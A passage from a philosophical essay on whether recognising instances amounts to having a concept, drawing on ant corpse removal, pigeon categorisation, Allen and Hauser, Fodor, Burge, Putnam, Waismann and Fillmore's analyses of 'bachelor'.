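When a harvester ant has been dead for about a day, the first nestmate to find the body usually touches it with her antennae, picks it up and carries it to the colony's refuse pile. Wilson, Durlach and Roth (1958), in *Chemical Releasers of Necrophoric Behavior in Ants*, investigated what prompts this behaviour. They soaked dead ants in acetone, daubed the extract on a small square of filter paper, and put the square near the nest entrance with five clean ones. In each of three trials, the first worker to meet the treated square took it to the refuse pile within five minutes. The workers mostly ignored the clean squares.

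They did the same with seeds, which ants normally ignore or store in the nest. Then the researchers put the extract on live workers. Nestmates carried the treated ants to the refuse pile, even though these ants were walking about and behaving normally. Each treated ant let herself be carried, with her legs folded in the posture ants adopt when others move them to a new nest, and then got up and walked home. This happened repeatedly over one to two hours.

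Wilson and colleagues also removed the sign from real corpses by soaking three dead workers in acetone for one to three weeks. The ants licked and chewed these bodies instead of taking them away, and carried one into the nest. When the experimenters retrieved one of the bodies and daubed it with extract, the same ants that had been licking it took it straight to the refuse pile.

Finally, they put a range of pure chemicals on paper squares. Several caused alarm or digging, but only oleic acid, a common fatty acid, made the ants treat the squares like corpses. The live ants in the 1958 experiments carried the whole extract, though people often retell the story as if those ants had been daubed with oleic acid.

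In *Dependence of Necrophoric Response to Oleic Acid on Social Context*, Gordon (1983) tested papers treated with pure oleic acid in four colonies of the same species. The ants took 45% of the papers to the refuse pile and 49% into the nest, and left the rest where they were. They usually took the papers to the refuse pile when many of the ants outside were tidying it or maintaining the nest, and into the nest, apparently as food, when many were feeding.

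Gordon also treated live workers with the acid. On Wilson's advice, she chilled fifteen of them beforehand to match the original procedure, and nestmates carried off two. The other thirteen revived, and nestmates inspected them and left them alone. In nine earlier trials without chilling, nestmates carried off none of the treated workers.

Other insects use more than one sign. Live Argentine ants carry two surface chemicals that diminish rapidly after death, according to *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects*. Choe, Millar and Rust (2009) argue in *Chemical signals associated with life inhibit necrophoresis in Argentine ants* that such signs normally stop nestmates from removing a living ant.

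In *Linoleic acid as corpse recognition signal in a social aphid*, Shibao, Kutsukake and colleagues (2022) found something similar in aphids whose soldiers clean the nest by pushing rubbish out with their heads. The soldiers pushed glass beads coated with linoleic acid, which seeps out of dead aphids, but seldom pushed live aphids coated with it. This doesn't establish that they knew the coated aphids were alive, because an observer counted an aphid as cleaned only if soldiers pushed it continuously for five seconds, and a live one might walk away first.

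### What would show a concept of death

Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, use the example of ants to separate two kinds of recognition. An animal that recognises an X can sort Xs from other things, perhaps by a property that Xs just happen to share. To recognise something as an X, the animal must also represent it as an X, independently of the look or smell that identified it. Allen and Hauser accept that ants recognise dead nestmates, but not that ants recognise that their nestmates are dead.

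Allen and Hauser assume that, in the ants' normal environment, the things with oleic acid on them are exactly the dead ants. If so, oleic acid would be related to death as "unmarried male who does not wear a wedding ring" is related to "bachelor" in the town. But Wilson and colleagues saw the bodies of queens and large workers that had died inside the nest stay there for three days while other ants licked them and moved them around. So the ants' method misses fresh corpses, which are natural cases. This doesn't undermine Allen and Hauser's distinction, which would apply even if the smell appeared at the moment of death.

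Human beings also rely on signs of death, but they can change which signs they trust. People used to treat a missing pulse as conclusive, but now that they know about resuscitation, they treat it only as evidence. A person who has mistaken a drugged man for a dead one will be more careful next time. Allen and Hauser's explanation is that people have a representation of death that is separate from the evidence for it, so they can compare the evidence with that representation.

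They propose two experiments to look for such a representation in animals. The first uses vervet monkeys, whose mothers recognise their own infants' distress calls. After an infant dies, the experimenters play a recording of its call from a hidden speaker. A mother who looks towards the speaker as usual gives no evidence of a concept of death. One who becomes agitated or starts searching may think the infant is nearby, or may be startled to hear it at all. A mother who doesn't react may have understood that her infant is gone for good, since one who thought it was merely missing would do better to look for it.

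A mother's failure to respond is the most interesting result but also the hardest to interpret, because she may not have heard the call or may think it came from someone else's infant. An obvious control would be to take living infants away and play their calls to their mothers, but Allen and Hauser reject this for wild monkeys on practical and ethical grounds.

In the second experiment, an animal receives a drug that makes it look dead, and its companions see it recover. The experimenters then drug the same animal again, and later a different one. If the companions react each time as they would to a corpse, they probably don't distinguish death from its signs. If neither drugged animal fools them any more, but they still react as they would to a corpse when they have seen an animal killed, this is good evidence that they have a concept of death. If they are more careful only about the first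 animal, the result is ambiguous, because they may lack the concept, or they may have it and think that this companion tends to play dead.

Allen and Hauser offered these as thought experiments, and even the best outcome of the second would leave room for doubt. An ant that learned to ignore oleic acid on anything that walks would stop carrying off live nestmates, but she might only have replaced a poor sign of death with a better one. Their other requirement, that an animal should be able to use what it has learned in a range of situations, is therefore important. A single improved sign is less likely to explain why a monkey treats a companion as dead when it hears a call, when it finds food and when it meets a rival.

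An animal may also have a concept related to death without having the human concept of death. The vervet mother might think of her infant as missing, and a monkey that understands death in monkeys might not know that a tree can die. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró (2020), in *Death is common, so is understanding it*, argue that researchers set the standard too high by taking the human concept as their model, and that a simpler concept of death is probably widespread.

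### Pigeons and photographs

Pigeons can sort things by more complicated signs than a smell. In 1964, the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that they had trained pigeons with colour photographs, giving them food for pecking only when the picture contained a person. The pigeons learned to peck mainly at those pictures, including ones they had never seen, even though the people varied in age, clothing and position.

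Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable followed this in 1976 with three experiments, using pictures of trees, of water and of a particular person. Allen and Hauser describe how the experimenters made the tree task difficult by including pictures of partial or distant trees, and near misses such as celery or a vine climbing a wall. The pigeons still pecked differently at pictures with and without trees. No short list of visual features picked out all the tree pictures, so Herrnstein's group suggested that the trees shared a family resemblance, as relatives can look alike without all having the same nose.

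The pigeons succeeded with new pictures, so they hadn't simply memorised the old ones. The title of the 1976 paper, *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, suggests that they had learned concepts. Allen and Hauser point out that the paper never defines "concept" and, outside the title, uses the word only for human concept formation. Elsewhere it uses "category", which could just mean a category that people use to describe the pigeons' behaviour.

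Allen and Hauser compare the pigeons to someone who has learned to tell distributors from other car engine parts by their shape. If the parts don't vary too much, this person may never make a mistake, but he doesn't know what a distributor is. Once he learns what distributors do, he can recognise one with an unfamiliar shape and reject a part that only looks like one. The pigeons may likewise have learned only to recognise the shapes of trees.

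Allen and Hauser object that the experiments gave no reason to think that the pigeons represented anything about trees beyond how they look. This objection doesn't depend on whether a plastic tree would have fooled the pigeons. In a footnote, they observe that nobody tested the pigeons with accurate models of trees, and that Allen has argued elsewhere against denying an animal mental states because it might misclassify things outside its normal experience. A hypothetical case can help to show that a learner represents more than appearance, as it does with distributors, but Allen and Hauser don't treat a wrong answer about one as proof on its own that the concept is missing.

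In 1988, D'Amato and van Sant trained cebus monkeys in a similar way, using slides with and without people. They thought they had some evidence that the monkeys had a concept of a person, but admitted that their method could not distinguish using a concept from responding in the same way to pictures that look alike. They doubted that more experiments of this kind would help.

### Why recognition is not enough to think with

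Fodor argued in *There Are No Recognitional Concepts* (1998) that having a concept never requires being able to recognise its instances. His argument depends on how concepts combine. Anyone who has the concepts "pet" and "fish" can think about pet fish without further training, so whatever it takes to have those two concepts, plus a grasp of how they fit together, must be enough to have the combined concept.

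Recognition abilities don't combine in this way. Someone may be able to recognise typical pets, such as cats and dogs, and typical fish, such as trout, without being able to recognise a typical pet fish. A goldfish is a poor example of both a pet and a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. Margolis and Laurence use the same example against prototype theory, since there is no obvious way to work out the prototype of "pet fish" from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish".

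Checking whether the goldfish is a pet and then whether it is a fish would work for a person who could recognise every pet and every fish. Nobody can do that, and a theory that required it would leave people with very few concepts. It is more reasonable to require only that she recognise good examples in good conditions, but a person who can do this for pets and for fish may still fail to recognise a pet fish. The good conditions can also conflict. A person who recognises bats by their outline at dusk and brown things by their colour at noon might never recognise a brown bat.

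Some combinations of concepts leave a recognition method without a typical look or practised examples to use. Fodor mentions Chaucer's grandmothers, who are easy to think about but have no typical look that anyone knows of. Nobody in the town can have practised recognising a bachelor with a ring, but the teacher can think about one by combining the two concepts. For Nora, the same combination describes something impossible. A thinker who can combine concepts will therefore have thoughts about hypothetical cases even if she was trained only on natural ones.

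Fodor's argument is more convincing against the claim that recognition is enough for a concept than against the claim that some concepts require it. Someone who thinks that having "red" requires recognising red things can say that having "red triangle" requires only having "red" and "triangle" and knowing how to combine them, without a separate ability to recognise red triangles. But this reply does not show that the gate, or an animal that can only sort, has a concept. Connecting the gate that detects bachelors to one that detects tall men would produce a third gate, not a thought about tall bachelors.

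A related argument concerns what follows from a classification. Richter (2020), in *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary*, quotes Brandom's remark that to classify something, in the most general sense, is just to respond to it differently from other things. Even a piece of iron classifies its surroundings in this sense, because it rusts in some and not in others. It reliably detects damp, but nobody thinks it has the concept of damp. Brandom follows Sellars, who held that words that played no part in inferences would only be labels.

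On Brandom's account, the iron has no grasp of what its classification implies or rules out. Someone who says that Pedro is a donkey is committed to saying that he is a mammal and can't also call him an invertebrate. These connections extend to hypothetical cases. Brandom supposes that his first pet was a fish and says that if it had been a donkey, it would have been a mammal. Two claims that could each be true of a blackberry can also conflict with each other. A blackberry can be red or ripe but not both, so someone who knows only how to spot blackberries has more to learn about them.

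Inference distinguishes the two women from the gate. If either of them decides that a man is a bachelor, she will conclude that he has no wife and will be surprised if he mentions his mother-in-law. Inference is less helpful for distinguishing Alice from Nora, because both inferred from Tom's ring, before the teacher's explanation, that he wasn't a bachelor. If every inference a person accepts helps to determine her concept, Alice had the rival concept until the teacher spoke. To avoid this result, Brandom would have to say which inferences belong to the concept and which only reflect beliefs about rings.

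Davidson set a much higher standard than either Brandom's or Fodor's. Parellada (2021) explains in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds* that, for Davidson, a creature that can tell cats from other things has the concept of a cat only if it also has many beliefs about cats, such as that they are living things and can climb trees. Davidson also argued that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that beliefs may be false, and that this understanding requires language. If I'm surprised to find no coin in my pocket, for example, I realise that my belief about the pocket was wrong.

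Davidson's standard rules out the pigeons and the vervets as well as the gate. It is reasonable to require several connected beliefs, but harder to accept that a learner must also have the concept of belief. An animal that looks for food where it last saw some, finds none and then looks elsewhere seems to have learned something about the food, even if it cannot think about its own mistake.

### Accounts that start from recognition

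Michael Dummett thought that a theory of understanding has to begin with the abilities people have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts*, he objected that if understanding "dog" consisted in having a mental item, such as an image, come to mind when one hears the word, we would still have to explain what makes that item stand for dogs. Defenders of mental representations answer that the abilities need explaining too, and that without representations it's hard to see how people can combine concepts into endless new thoughts.

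Dummett concluded that understanding a statement means being able to recognise what would establish it. Understanding a statement in arithmetic, for example, means being able to recognise a proof of it when shown one. He argued that a grasp of meaning beyond such an ability could never show in what people do, so nobody could teach it or tell whether anyone else had it.

Dummett's theory explains understanding as recognition, but it doesn't favour the gate or the newcomer's rule. The fact that Tom is a man who has never married establishes that he is a bachelor. Anyone who could recognise that this settles the question would still call him a bachelor when he had the ring on. Nora wouldn't, so she understands the sentence "Tom is a bachelor" differently from her teacher, even though they agree about everyone they have met. For Dummett, recognition is the ability to respond correctly to possible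 evidence, which a perfect record with natural cases doesn't guarantee.

The theory has more trouble with questions that no evidence could now answer. Suppose a hermit died a thousand years ago and left no trace of whether he had ever married. Most people think they understand the statement that he was a bachelor, and that it is either true or false. Dummett could explain how we understand it, because we know what would have settled the matter at the time. But he doubted that we can assume such a statement is true or false if nobody can settle it. That doubt is hard to accept, because whether the hermit had a wife doesn't seem to depend on what records survive.

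In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke argued that the ability to recognise instances is part of having some concepts but not others. On his account, a thinker has an observational concept such as "square" only if seeing a thing as square makes her willing, without further reasoning, to judge that it is square. She must also be able to apply the concept to things she can't see. To judge that a box in a locked cupboard is square, she has to judge that it has the same shape that square things appear to have when she sees them in normal conditions.

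Allen and Hauser make a similar concession when they set aside "red" and "square" as closer to perception than "tree" or "person". Fodor made no such concession, even for "red", as his paper's subtitle, "(Not Even RED)", shows. Peacocke's account seems more plausible for "red" than Fodor allowed, since a blind expert on light might know everything about the wavelengths and still seem to lack a concept that sighted people have. The account doesn't apply directly to "bachelor", because bachelors don't look any particular way.

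Peacocke's test for whether two concepts are the same does apply, however. As the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes it, concepts differ if substituting one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. The thought that the town's bachelors are bachelors is uninformative, but a visitor might learn something from being told that they are the town's unmarried men without rings.

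Ruth Millikan treats the concept of a kind as an ability to identify the kind again on later occasions, so that what a person learns from one cat will be useful with the next. The signs people use to identify a kind can vary and sometimes mislead. *Thoughts of Real Kinds* (2014) objects that psychologists who found that people believe in hidden essences did not say what it is to think of a natural kind. Millikan's answer makes it easy, perhaps too easy, to attribute concepts to animals. In *Animal concepts*, Allen (1998) asks whether it would mean that an animal acquires a simple concept whenever it undergoes classical conditioning, as Pavlov's dogs did.

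### Allen's criterion

Allen later proposed a test that is more demanding than sorting but doesn't require language. According to *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), researchers should look for evidence that an animal monitors its own sorting. Parellada quotes the full criterion, on which it is reasonable to attribute the concept of an X to an animal if the animal

1. systematically tells some Xs from some non-Xs,
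2. can detect some of its own mistakes in doing this, and
3. can learn to do it better as a result.

Allen's reason is that an animal can't notice that it has misclassified something unless it has a standard to compare its response with. This standard must be a representation of the thing that is independent of what the animal perceives at the time, because the thing's appearance is what misled the animal. The representation would serve the same function as the separate representation of death that Allen and Hauser were looking for.

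The ants show no sign of meeting the second condition. Nestmates kept carrying off the treated workers as if they were dead, even though the workers got up and walked home, which is about as clear a correction as an ant could receive. Wilson and colleagues don't report whether the same ants did the carrying each time, so each carrier may have made the mistake only once. The pigeons improved with training, but the experimenters supplied the corrections. A pigeon that pecks at celery, gets no food and pecks less next time has learned from an error but may not have detected it.

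It is hard to tell in practice whether an animal is detecting its own errors. Researchers have tested whether apes, macaques, a dolphin, pigeons and rats know when they are unsure, but Smith, Beran and colleagues acknowledge in *Animal Metacognition* that simple associations could make animals appear to know this in some of the tests. For example, an animal might learn that certain stimuli usually lead to no reward and avoid them, without judging how well it is doing.

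Allen says his conditions need not be necessary or sufficient for having a concept. He compares them to finding a victim's blood on someone's socks, which is a good reason to suspect him of murder but isn't what makes him a murderer. Parellada finds this too modest. He thinks Allen's own argument treats the conditions as sufficient, and that the proposal is therefore partly about what a concept is, not just about how to find evidence of one.

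The club could test this disagreement by fitting its gate with a second camera. Whenever a man the gate had admitted left with his wife, the gate would record a mistake and adjust its settings. This gate would meet all three conditions, at least as Parellada states them. Most people would still say it lacked the concept "bachelor", because it can't use its classifications for anything except opening and closing, so Allen's caveat seems wise. Self-correction is good evidence of a concept in an animal whose workings we don't know, but weaker evidence in a machine built to correct itself in this way.

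Nora meets the criterion more convincingly than the gate does. Suppose she sees Will's bare finger, takes him for a bachelor and invites him to one of the matchmaker's dinners. When his wife comes to the door, Nora crosses him off her list without anyone telling her to, and from then on she checks the marriage register before sending invitations. Alice would do the same. It is therefore reasonable, by Allen's criterion, to credit both women with a concept.

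But Nora's correction doesn't show which concept she has. Will is married, so he falls under neither "bachelor" nor the ring rival, and the correction fits both equally well. The same is true of every mistake she could make and correct in the town, since the two concepts apply to the same people there. Allen and Hauser accept a similar limitation in their own experiments, which they say could show that an animal has concepts but not exactly which ones. The criterion can distinguish Alice from Nora only if they meet a man who falls under one concept but not the other, such as Tom with his grandfather's ring on.

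## Whether correct verdicts on hypothetical cases are necessary

Nora's wrong answer about Tom counts against her only if people who have the concept "bachelor" would normally classify him correctly. Under premise 3, a learner who has the target concept must follow the target rather than a rival, and a wrong verdict on a hypothetical case is the usual evidence that she follows a rival. But people who plainly have a concept also misclassify cases, both real and hypothetical.

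### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

Shea's example of the man who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles comes from Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979). Burge's patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that it is better than liver cancer. He also thinks that he now has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he drops the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

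Most people would say that he had been afraid he had arthritis in his thigh. If so, he had the concept all along and used it to think something false. In one respect his error is worse than Nora's, because thighs really do ache and so he was wrong about a natural case.

Burge then imagines a second situation in which the patient has the same body, pains and history up to his visit to the doctor, and has heard and spoken the same words. But doctors and well-informed laypeople there use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh, and dictionaries define it that way. Burge concludes that the patient in this second situation has no thoughts about arthritis. The word means something else there, and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the concept. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is thinking about the wider range of ailments, and he may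 be right.

In both situations the patient is disposed to agree that arthritis can occur in the thigh. If Carnap's linguist had questioned him before he saw the doctor, he would have given the same answers in both, and the linguist would have recorded the same intension. On Burge's view the patient still has different concepts in the two situations, so a person's own verdicts on actual and hypothetical cases do not determine which concept that person has.

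Alice could have a double in another town, where everyone uses "bachelor" only for unmarried men without rings. Both women refuse to call Tom a bachelor when he has his ring on, but only Alice is wrong. The study questions in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Burge, 'Individualism and the mental'* mention that the thought experiment can also run in reverse. A newcomer who correctly takes "bachelor" to mean any unmarried man could move, unchanged, to the other town, where she would be mistaken.

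Not everyone accepts Burge's description. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks the argument proves much less than its proponents claim. One alternative description is that the patient had his own concept, which covered some ailments of the thigh, and that what he thought was true. But then he should have told the doctor that they were using the word differently and gone on believing that he had the ailment he had always called "arthritis", and he did neither. Another alternative is that he was wrong only about the word. He probably did have such a false belief, but it doesn't explain his fear, which was about his leg.

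Burge's is therefore the best description of this patient. It would be less convincing for a patient who refused to accept the correction. The correction need not happen, since Burge remarks that the patient could have died as soon as he mentioned his fear.

### Elms, beeches and deference

Putnam's example of elms and beeches, from his 1975 essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'", is more extreme. Burge's patient knew a good deal about arthritis, but Putnam knew nothing that distinguished elms from beeches. To him both were large trees that lose their leaves. Yet if he had pointed to a beech and said "that's an elm", he would have said something false. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some speakers can tell the two trees apart and everyone else can use the words by relying on those speakers.

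Putnam could not tell elms from beeches, which are natural cases. Yet he could surely think about elms, since he wondered how they differ from beeches. If so, a person can have a concept without being accurate about either natural or hypothetical cases.

Roughly, deference is supposed to secure the concept because the speaker intends to use a word as others do and would let at least some of them correct her. Their use follows the target concept, so her word expresses that concept even where her own answers are wrong. Putnam summed up his view by saying that meanings are not in the head. According to *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that meanings are in the head, but that things outside it, including social conventions, help determine which meanings they are.

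Deference can explain how a concept spreads through a community, but not how the community came to have it. If everyone in the town relied on someone else to say what a bachelor is, nobody's use of the word would determine whether it applied to Tom. So some speakers must follow the target without deferring to others, and premise 3 applies directly to them.

Nora does not defer to her teacher about Tom, and the gate at the men's club does not defer to anyone, since it does not represent other people as using a word for the men it admits. So neither can borrow the concept from the townspeople, as Burge's patient borrows the concept of arthritis from his doctors.

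Even if a learner has nobody to defer to, her own verdicts may not determine what her concepts apply to. *Interview With Tyler Burge* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014) summarizes Burge's position as the view that many mental states depend on relations to the physical, or "in some cases social" environment. Oscar had no chemist to consult in 1750, but on Putnam's view his word "water" applied only to the kind of liquid around him. A hermit could likewise be wrong about a plastic bee, even with nobody to correct her.

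This helps when something in the environment distinguishes the target from the rival. Nothing in the town does so for "bachelor", because none of its unmarried men has a ring and bachelors have no hidden nature. A learner who answers like Nora and defers to nobody therefore cannot use the defence that works for Burge's patient.

### Cases that nobody has settled

Relying on other speakers helps only if they have an answer. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher from the Vienna Circle, argued in 1945 that sometimes they have none. Suppose you see a cat, and later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. Is it a cat with extraordinary properties, or does it belong to a new species?

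Waismann called this feature of words open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say a word has open texture if there could be an object such that neither the established use of the word nor any other fact determines whether the word applies to it. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness, which people can reduce by laying down a rule. We could agree, for example, to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. No rule would remove open texture, because we do not know in advance where doubts will arise. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, likewise reasons that nobody can envisage every situation in which a word might apply.

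When Karl hesitated over the man-hawk, Carnap concluded that Karl did not completely understand his own word. Waismann, by contrast, holds that a person who hesitates over the gigantic animal may understand "cat" as well as anyone does.

Ben-Yami (2025) objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The objection has some force, because Waismann asks whether we can be certain that the animal next door is a cat, which is partly a question about how much we have found out. If a vet discovered that the giant animal had ordinary cats for parents and a disease of the pituitary gland, most people would call it a large, sick cat, and it would have been a cat before the discovery too.

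Many philosophers would say something similar about all words for natural kinds, because they think such words apply to whatever shares the right underlying nature, which science can discover. Waismann used one of these words, "gold", in his example of a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts do not take a side on the metaphysics, but they doubt that the sciences determine how to classify every possible case. Biologists study creatures on this planet, or at least creatures with a similar history, and have had no reason to decide how to classify an animal that comes back from the dead.

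If a hypothetical case has no correct verdict, a learner's verdict on it cannot show that she lacks the concept. Being too confident in that verdict does not seem to show this either. Suppose she has always insisted that an animal the size of a house could not be a cat. If such animals appeared, Shapiro and Roberts would expect speakers to decide whether to call them cats, to use "cat" in two senses, or to invent new words. Speakers might well decide, as she did, that the animals are not cats.

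### Is the Pope a bachelor?

Waismann illustrated simple definitions with "planet", and Shapiro and Roberts suggest in a footnote that "a bachelor is an unmarried male" might be a better choice. But "bachelor" also has disputed cases. The linguist Charles Fillmore pointed out several, which George Lakoff made widely known in the 1980s, including the Pope, a man who has lived with his partner for many years without marrying, and a man who grew up in the jungle away from human society. A man from a society without marriage raises the same difficulty.

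In an essay that Geeraerts (2006) reprinted in *Cognitive Linguistics*, Fillmore explains how such cases can arise even when a word has a simple definition. He defines an orphan as a child whose parents are dead. But people rarely call a man in his twenties an orphan, and in an old joke, a young man murders his parents and asks the court for mercy because he is an orphan. Fillmore thinks the word presupposes a background in which children need care and their parents normally provide it, so he would not add an age limit or a clause about murder to the definition. The odd cases are those in which this background does not hold.

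For "bachelor", the background is presumably a society in which most men marry at around a certain age and unmarried men are free to marry. The Pope is not free to marry, and the man with a long-standing partner already has much of what marriage would give him. In a society without marriage, every man is unmarried, but calling them all bachelors would be rather like calling someone a vegetarian because he can't afford meat. Fillmore points out that people do not use "vegetarian" that way.

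Linguists disagree about how to treat priests, whose position is much like the Pope's. According to Vervaeke and Green (1997), Lakoff thinks that people hesitate over whether priests are bachelors because priests fall outside the idealised picture of marriage on which the word "bachelor" depends. Anna Wierzbicka would instead add to the definition that a bachelor is a man whom people think of as marriageable, which would clearly exclude priests. Vervaeke and Green also use her proposal to explain the hesitation, arguing that unmarried but ineligible men are rare, so people do not readily think of eligibility when asked about a priest.

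One could also hold that the Pope is a bachelor but it is odd to say so, or that nobody has settled whether he is one. People would hesitate if any of these views were right, so their hesitation does little to help us choose between them.

The blog post *On married bachelors* argues that one can consistently call some married men bachelors. Bachman signs marriage papers so that someone can get health insurance or immigration status, then goes on living exactly as before. Marvin has left his wife, who has moved far away, but has never divorced her. The dictionary view, as Evans and Green (2006) call it in *Encyclopaedic View*, is that "bachelor" means "unmarried adult male", while bachelor pads and dirty laundry are things people happen to associate with bachelors. Its supporters would say that Bachman only lives like a bachelor, which seems the more natural description. But the word may be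 acquiring a second sense. Persson, in *Frames for the Semantics of Bachelor*, notes that its senses already range from a marital status to an academic position.

Two people can disagree about the Pope, or about Bachman, and both still have the concept most speakers have. Premise 3 would therefore be false if it required one particular verdict on every possible man.

### Why Tom is different

A learner may fail on a hypothetical case because the question has no settled answer, as with the gigantic cat. Other cases have an answer but are so remote that getting it wrong is only weak evidence that the learner lacks the concept. Suppose a machine builds an exact copy of Sam, including his memories of his wedding. The copy has never married anyone, so he is presumably unmarried. A person who says the copy is married because he remembers the ceremony is confused about copies of people, but she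 may still understand "bachelor" perfectly well.

A learner may answer wrongly because it lacks information or is not paying attention. Nora took Will for a bachelor because she did not know he had a wife. The question can also be ambiguous. Vervaeke and Green suggest that volunteers may be slow to say whether ducks are farm animals because the question could be about all ducks or only some. A slow or wrong answer would then not be evidence about their concept of a farm animal.

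A learner may rely on a feature that is irrelevant to whether the concept applies. The learner's verdict then changes when that feature changes, though the correct verdict stays the same.

Nora's error about Tom is of this last sort. She does not lack information or attention, because she knows that he has never married and that the ring was his grandfather's, and she has thought about the question. The case is not remote, because Tom only has to open a drawer and put the ring on. It also differs from the Pope's case, because Tom lives in a society with marriage, is the right age, and is free to marry.

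The case may not have a settled answer. Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". Leaving aside adoption and stepmothers, the woman who produced the egg, the woman who carried the child and the woman who raised it used to be the same person. Once technology separated these roles, Blackburn thinks, it became pointless to ask who was the "real" mother. Similarly, no unmarried man in the town has ever worn a wedding ring, so the townspeople's use of "bachelor" may never have settled what to call one who does.

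But people have reasons to care about each of the roles that "mother" combined. A doctor may want to know whose egg it was, and a school may want to know who is bringing the child up. The townspeople look at rings only to find out who is married. If they already know that Tom isn't, they have no reason to consider his ring.

Fillmore describes a legal question of the same kind. Agreements are usually either spoken, or written and signed, and lawyers had to decide how to treat those that are written but not signed. They asked why the law separates the two sorts of agreement, and they apply the rules for oral agreements because the signature matters more for their purposes than the writing. The same approach gives an immediate answer for Tom. But if the town had a custom that any man who puts on a wedding ring gives up the right to marry, his case would be as doubtful as the Pope's.

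Burge's patient also seems to have relied on an irrelevant feature, the rough resemblance between the pain in his thigh and the pain in his wrists. So this kind of error is evidence about the rule a learner follows, but it does not prove that the learner lacks the concept. The patient has something that Nora lacks, which philosophers could describe in several ways.

### Weaker requirements

One could require a learner to be correct on nearby cases, to be correct on reflection, to accept correction, or to be right for the right reason, instead of requiring correct verdicts on all hypothetical cases.

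Another useful test is Lucy, a four-year-old who has heard the word "bachelor" only in connection with two uncles who live in untidy flats. She thinks that a bachelor is a man with an untidy flat, and that Uncle Joe would stop being one if he cleaned up. The table shows how each learner does before anyone corrects them.

| Requirement | Nora | Alice | Burge's patient | Lucy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
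| Correct on nearby cases | no | no | no | no |
| Correct on reflection | no | perhaps | no | no |
| Correctable when told | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Right for the right reason | no | no | in part | no |

Everyone gets some nearby cases wrong, so requiring correct verdicts on all of them is too strict if Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis. Requiring correct verdicts on most of them would be too lenient. If an ordinary bachelor from the town is described by twenty yes-or-no features and these are changed one at a time, Nora's rule is right about nineteen of the altered people and wrong only about the man with the ring. Her one error matters because of what it shows about her rule, and counting errors does not capture this.

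If Alice asked herself why people look at rings, she might realise without help that Tom's ring made no difference. Nora would think it over and reach the same verdict as before. But Burge's patient could not discover by reflection that arthritis affects only joints, because nothing he has heard implies it.

Reflection can also make people's answers worse. Vervaeke and Green describe research by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay on the word "lie". Most people define a lie as a false statement. Yet if a woman says something she believes to be false, meaning to deceive, and it happens to be true, most people still call it a lie. Their verdict is more accurate than their definition, so someone who changed the verdict to fit the definition would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

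Accepting correction separates Alice and the patient from Nora, as it should. This condition is less demanding than Allen's criterion for animals, which requires a creature to detect some of its own mistakes. But Lucy meets it too easily. She agrees if her mother tells her that a bachelor is a man who has never married, but she would also have agreed if her mother had told her, as a joke, that a bachelor is a man who owns a parrot.

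The patient's reaction is more impressive than Lucy's because it fits with what else he knows. He stops thinking he has arthritis in his thigh and looks for another explanation of the pain. Alice, once corrected, will realise that other men with rings might also be bachelors and that she should check the marriage register. Lucy changes her answer about Uncle Joe but may give the old answer again about her other uncle.

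Refusing a correction does not always count against a person either. A rheumatologist with evidence that arthritis can begin in muscle might dispute the dictionary, and her colleagues would take her to be making a surprising claim about the disease. Fillmore reports that a defence lawyer asked a prospective juror whether he accepted that a man is innocent until proven guilty. The juror answered that one should treat the man as innocent, but that it would be strange to say he actually was. When the lawyer repeated the question, the juror said that if the man was innocent there was no need for a trial, and the court excused him. The juror understood innocence but was using the word in its ordinary sense, which depends on who committed the crime. The lawyer was using the legal sense, in which a person is innocent until a court declares him guilty. Nora, too, is entitled to say that she and the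 teacher are using a word differently, but then she cannot claim to be using the teacher's concept.

The requirement that a learner be right for the right reason comes closest to explaining what is wrong with Nora's rule. She calls a man a bachelor because he is unmarried and wears no ring, but the ring is irrelevant. Among the people she actually meets, she would reach the same verdicts by considering only sex and marital status. To establish that the ring is part of her reason, one has to ask what she would say about an unmarried man who wears one. Requiring the right reason therefore still involves hypothetical cases, but only those that separate a relevant feature from one that has always gone with it.

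Fillmore gives an example in which even complete accuracy is not enough for understanding. He heard that some publishers of pornographic novels want exciting words on every page, so that a customer who opens the book anywhere will find some. They say such a book has high "flip strength". Fillmore points out that a computer could easily measure this, but that nobody truly understands the term without knowing why publishers care about it. The computer would be right even about novels that nobody has written yet, without any information about customers in bookshops.

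But it is too strict to require everyone who has a concept to apply it for the right reason. Putnam has no reason of his own for calling one tree an elm and another a beech. The patient has good reasons for some of his beliefs about arthritis but a bad one for believing that he has it in his thigh.

Combining these requirements works better than using any one of them alone. To have the target concept, a learner must either follow it herself, for the right reason, or defer to people who do, while knowing enough to make some use of what they tell her. The teacher meets this condition in the first way, and Alice, Putnam and the patient meet it in the second. Nora and the gate do not meet it. If "follow" in premise 3 covers both ways, Burge's and Putnam's examples do not refute the premise, and Nora still lacks the target concept although she is right about every natural case. The premise's critics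 are right that no particular verdict on a hypothetical case is necessary.

### Having a concept in part

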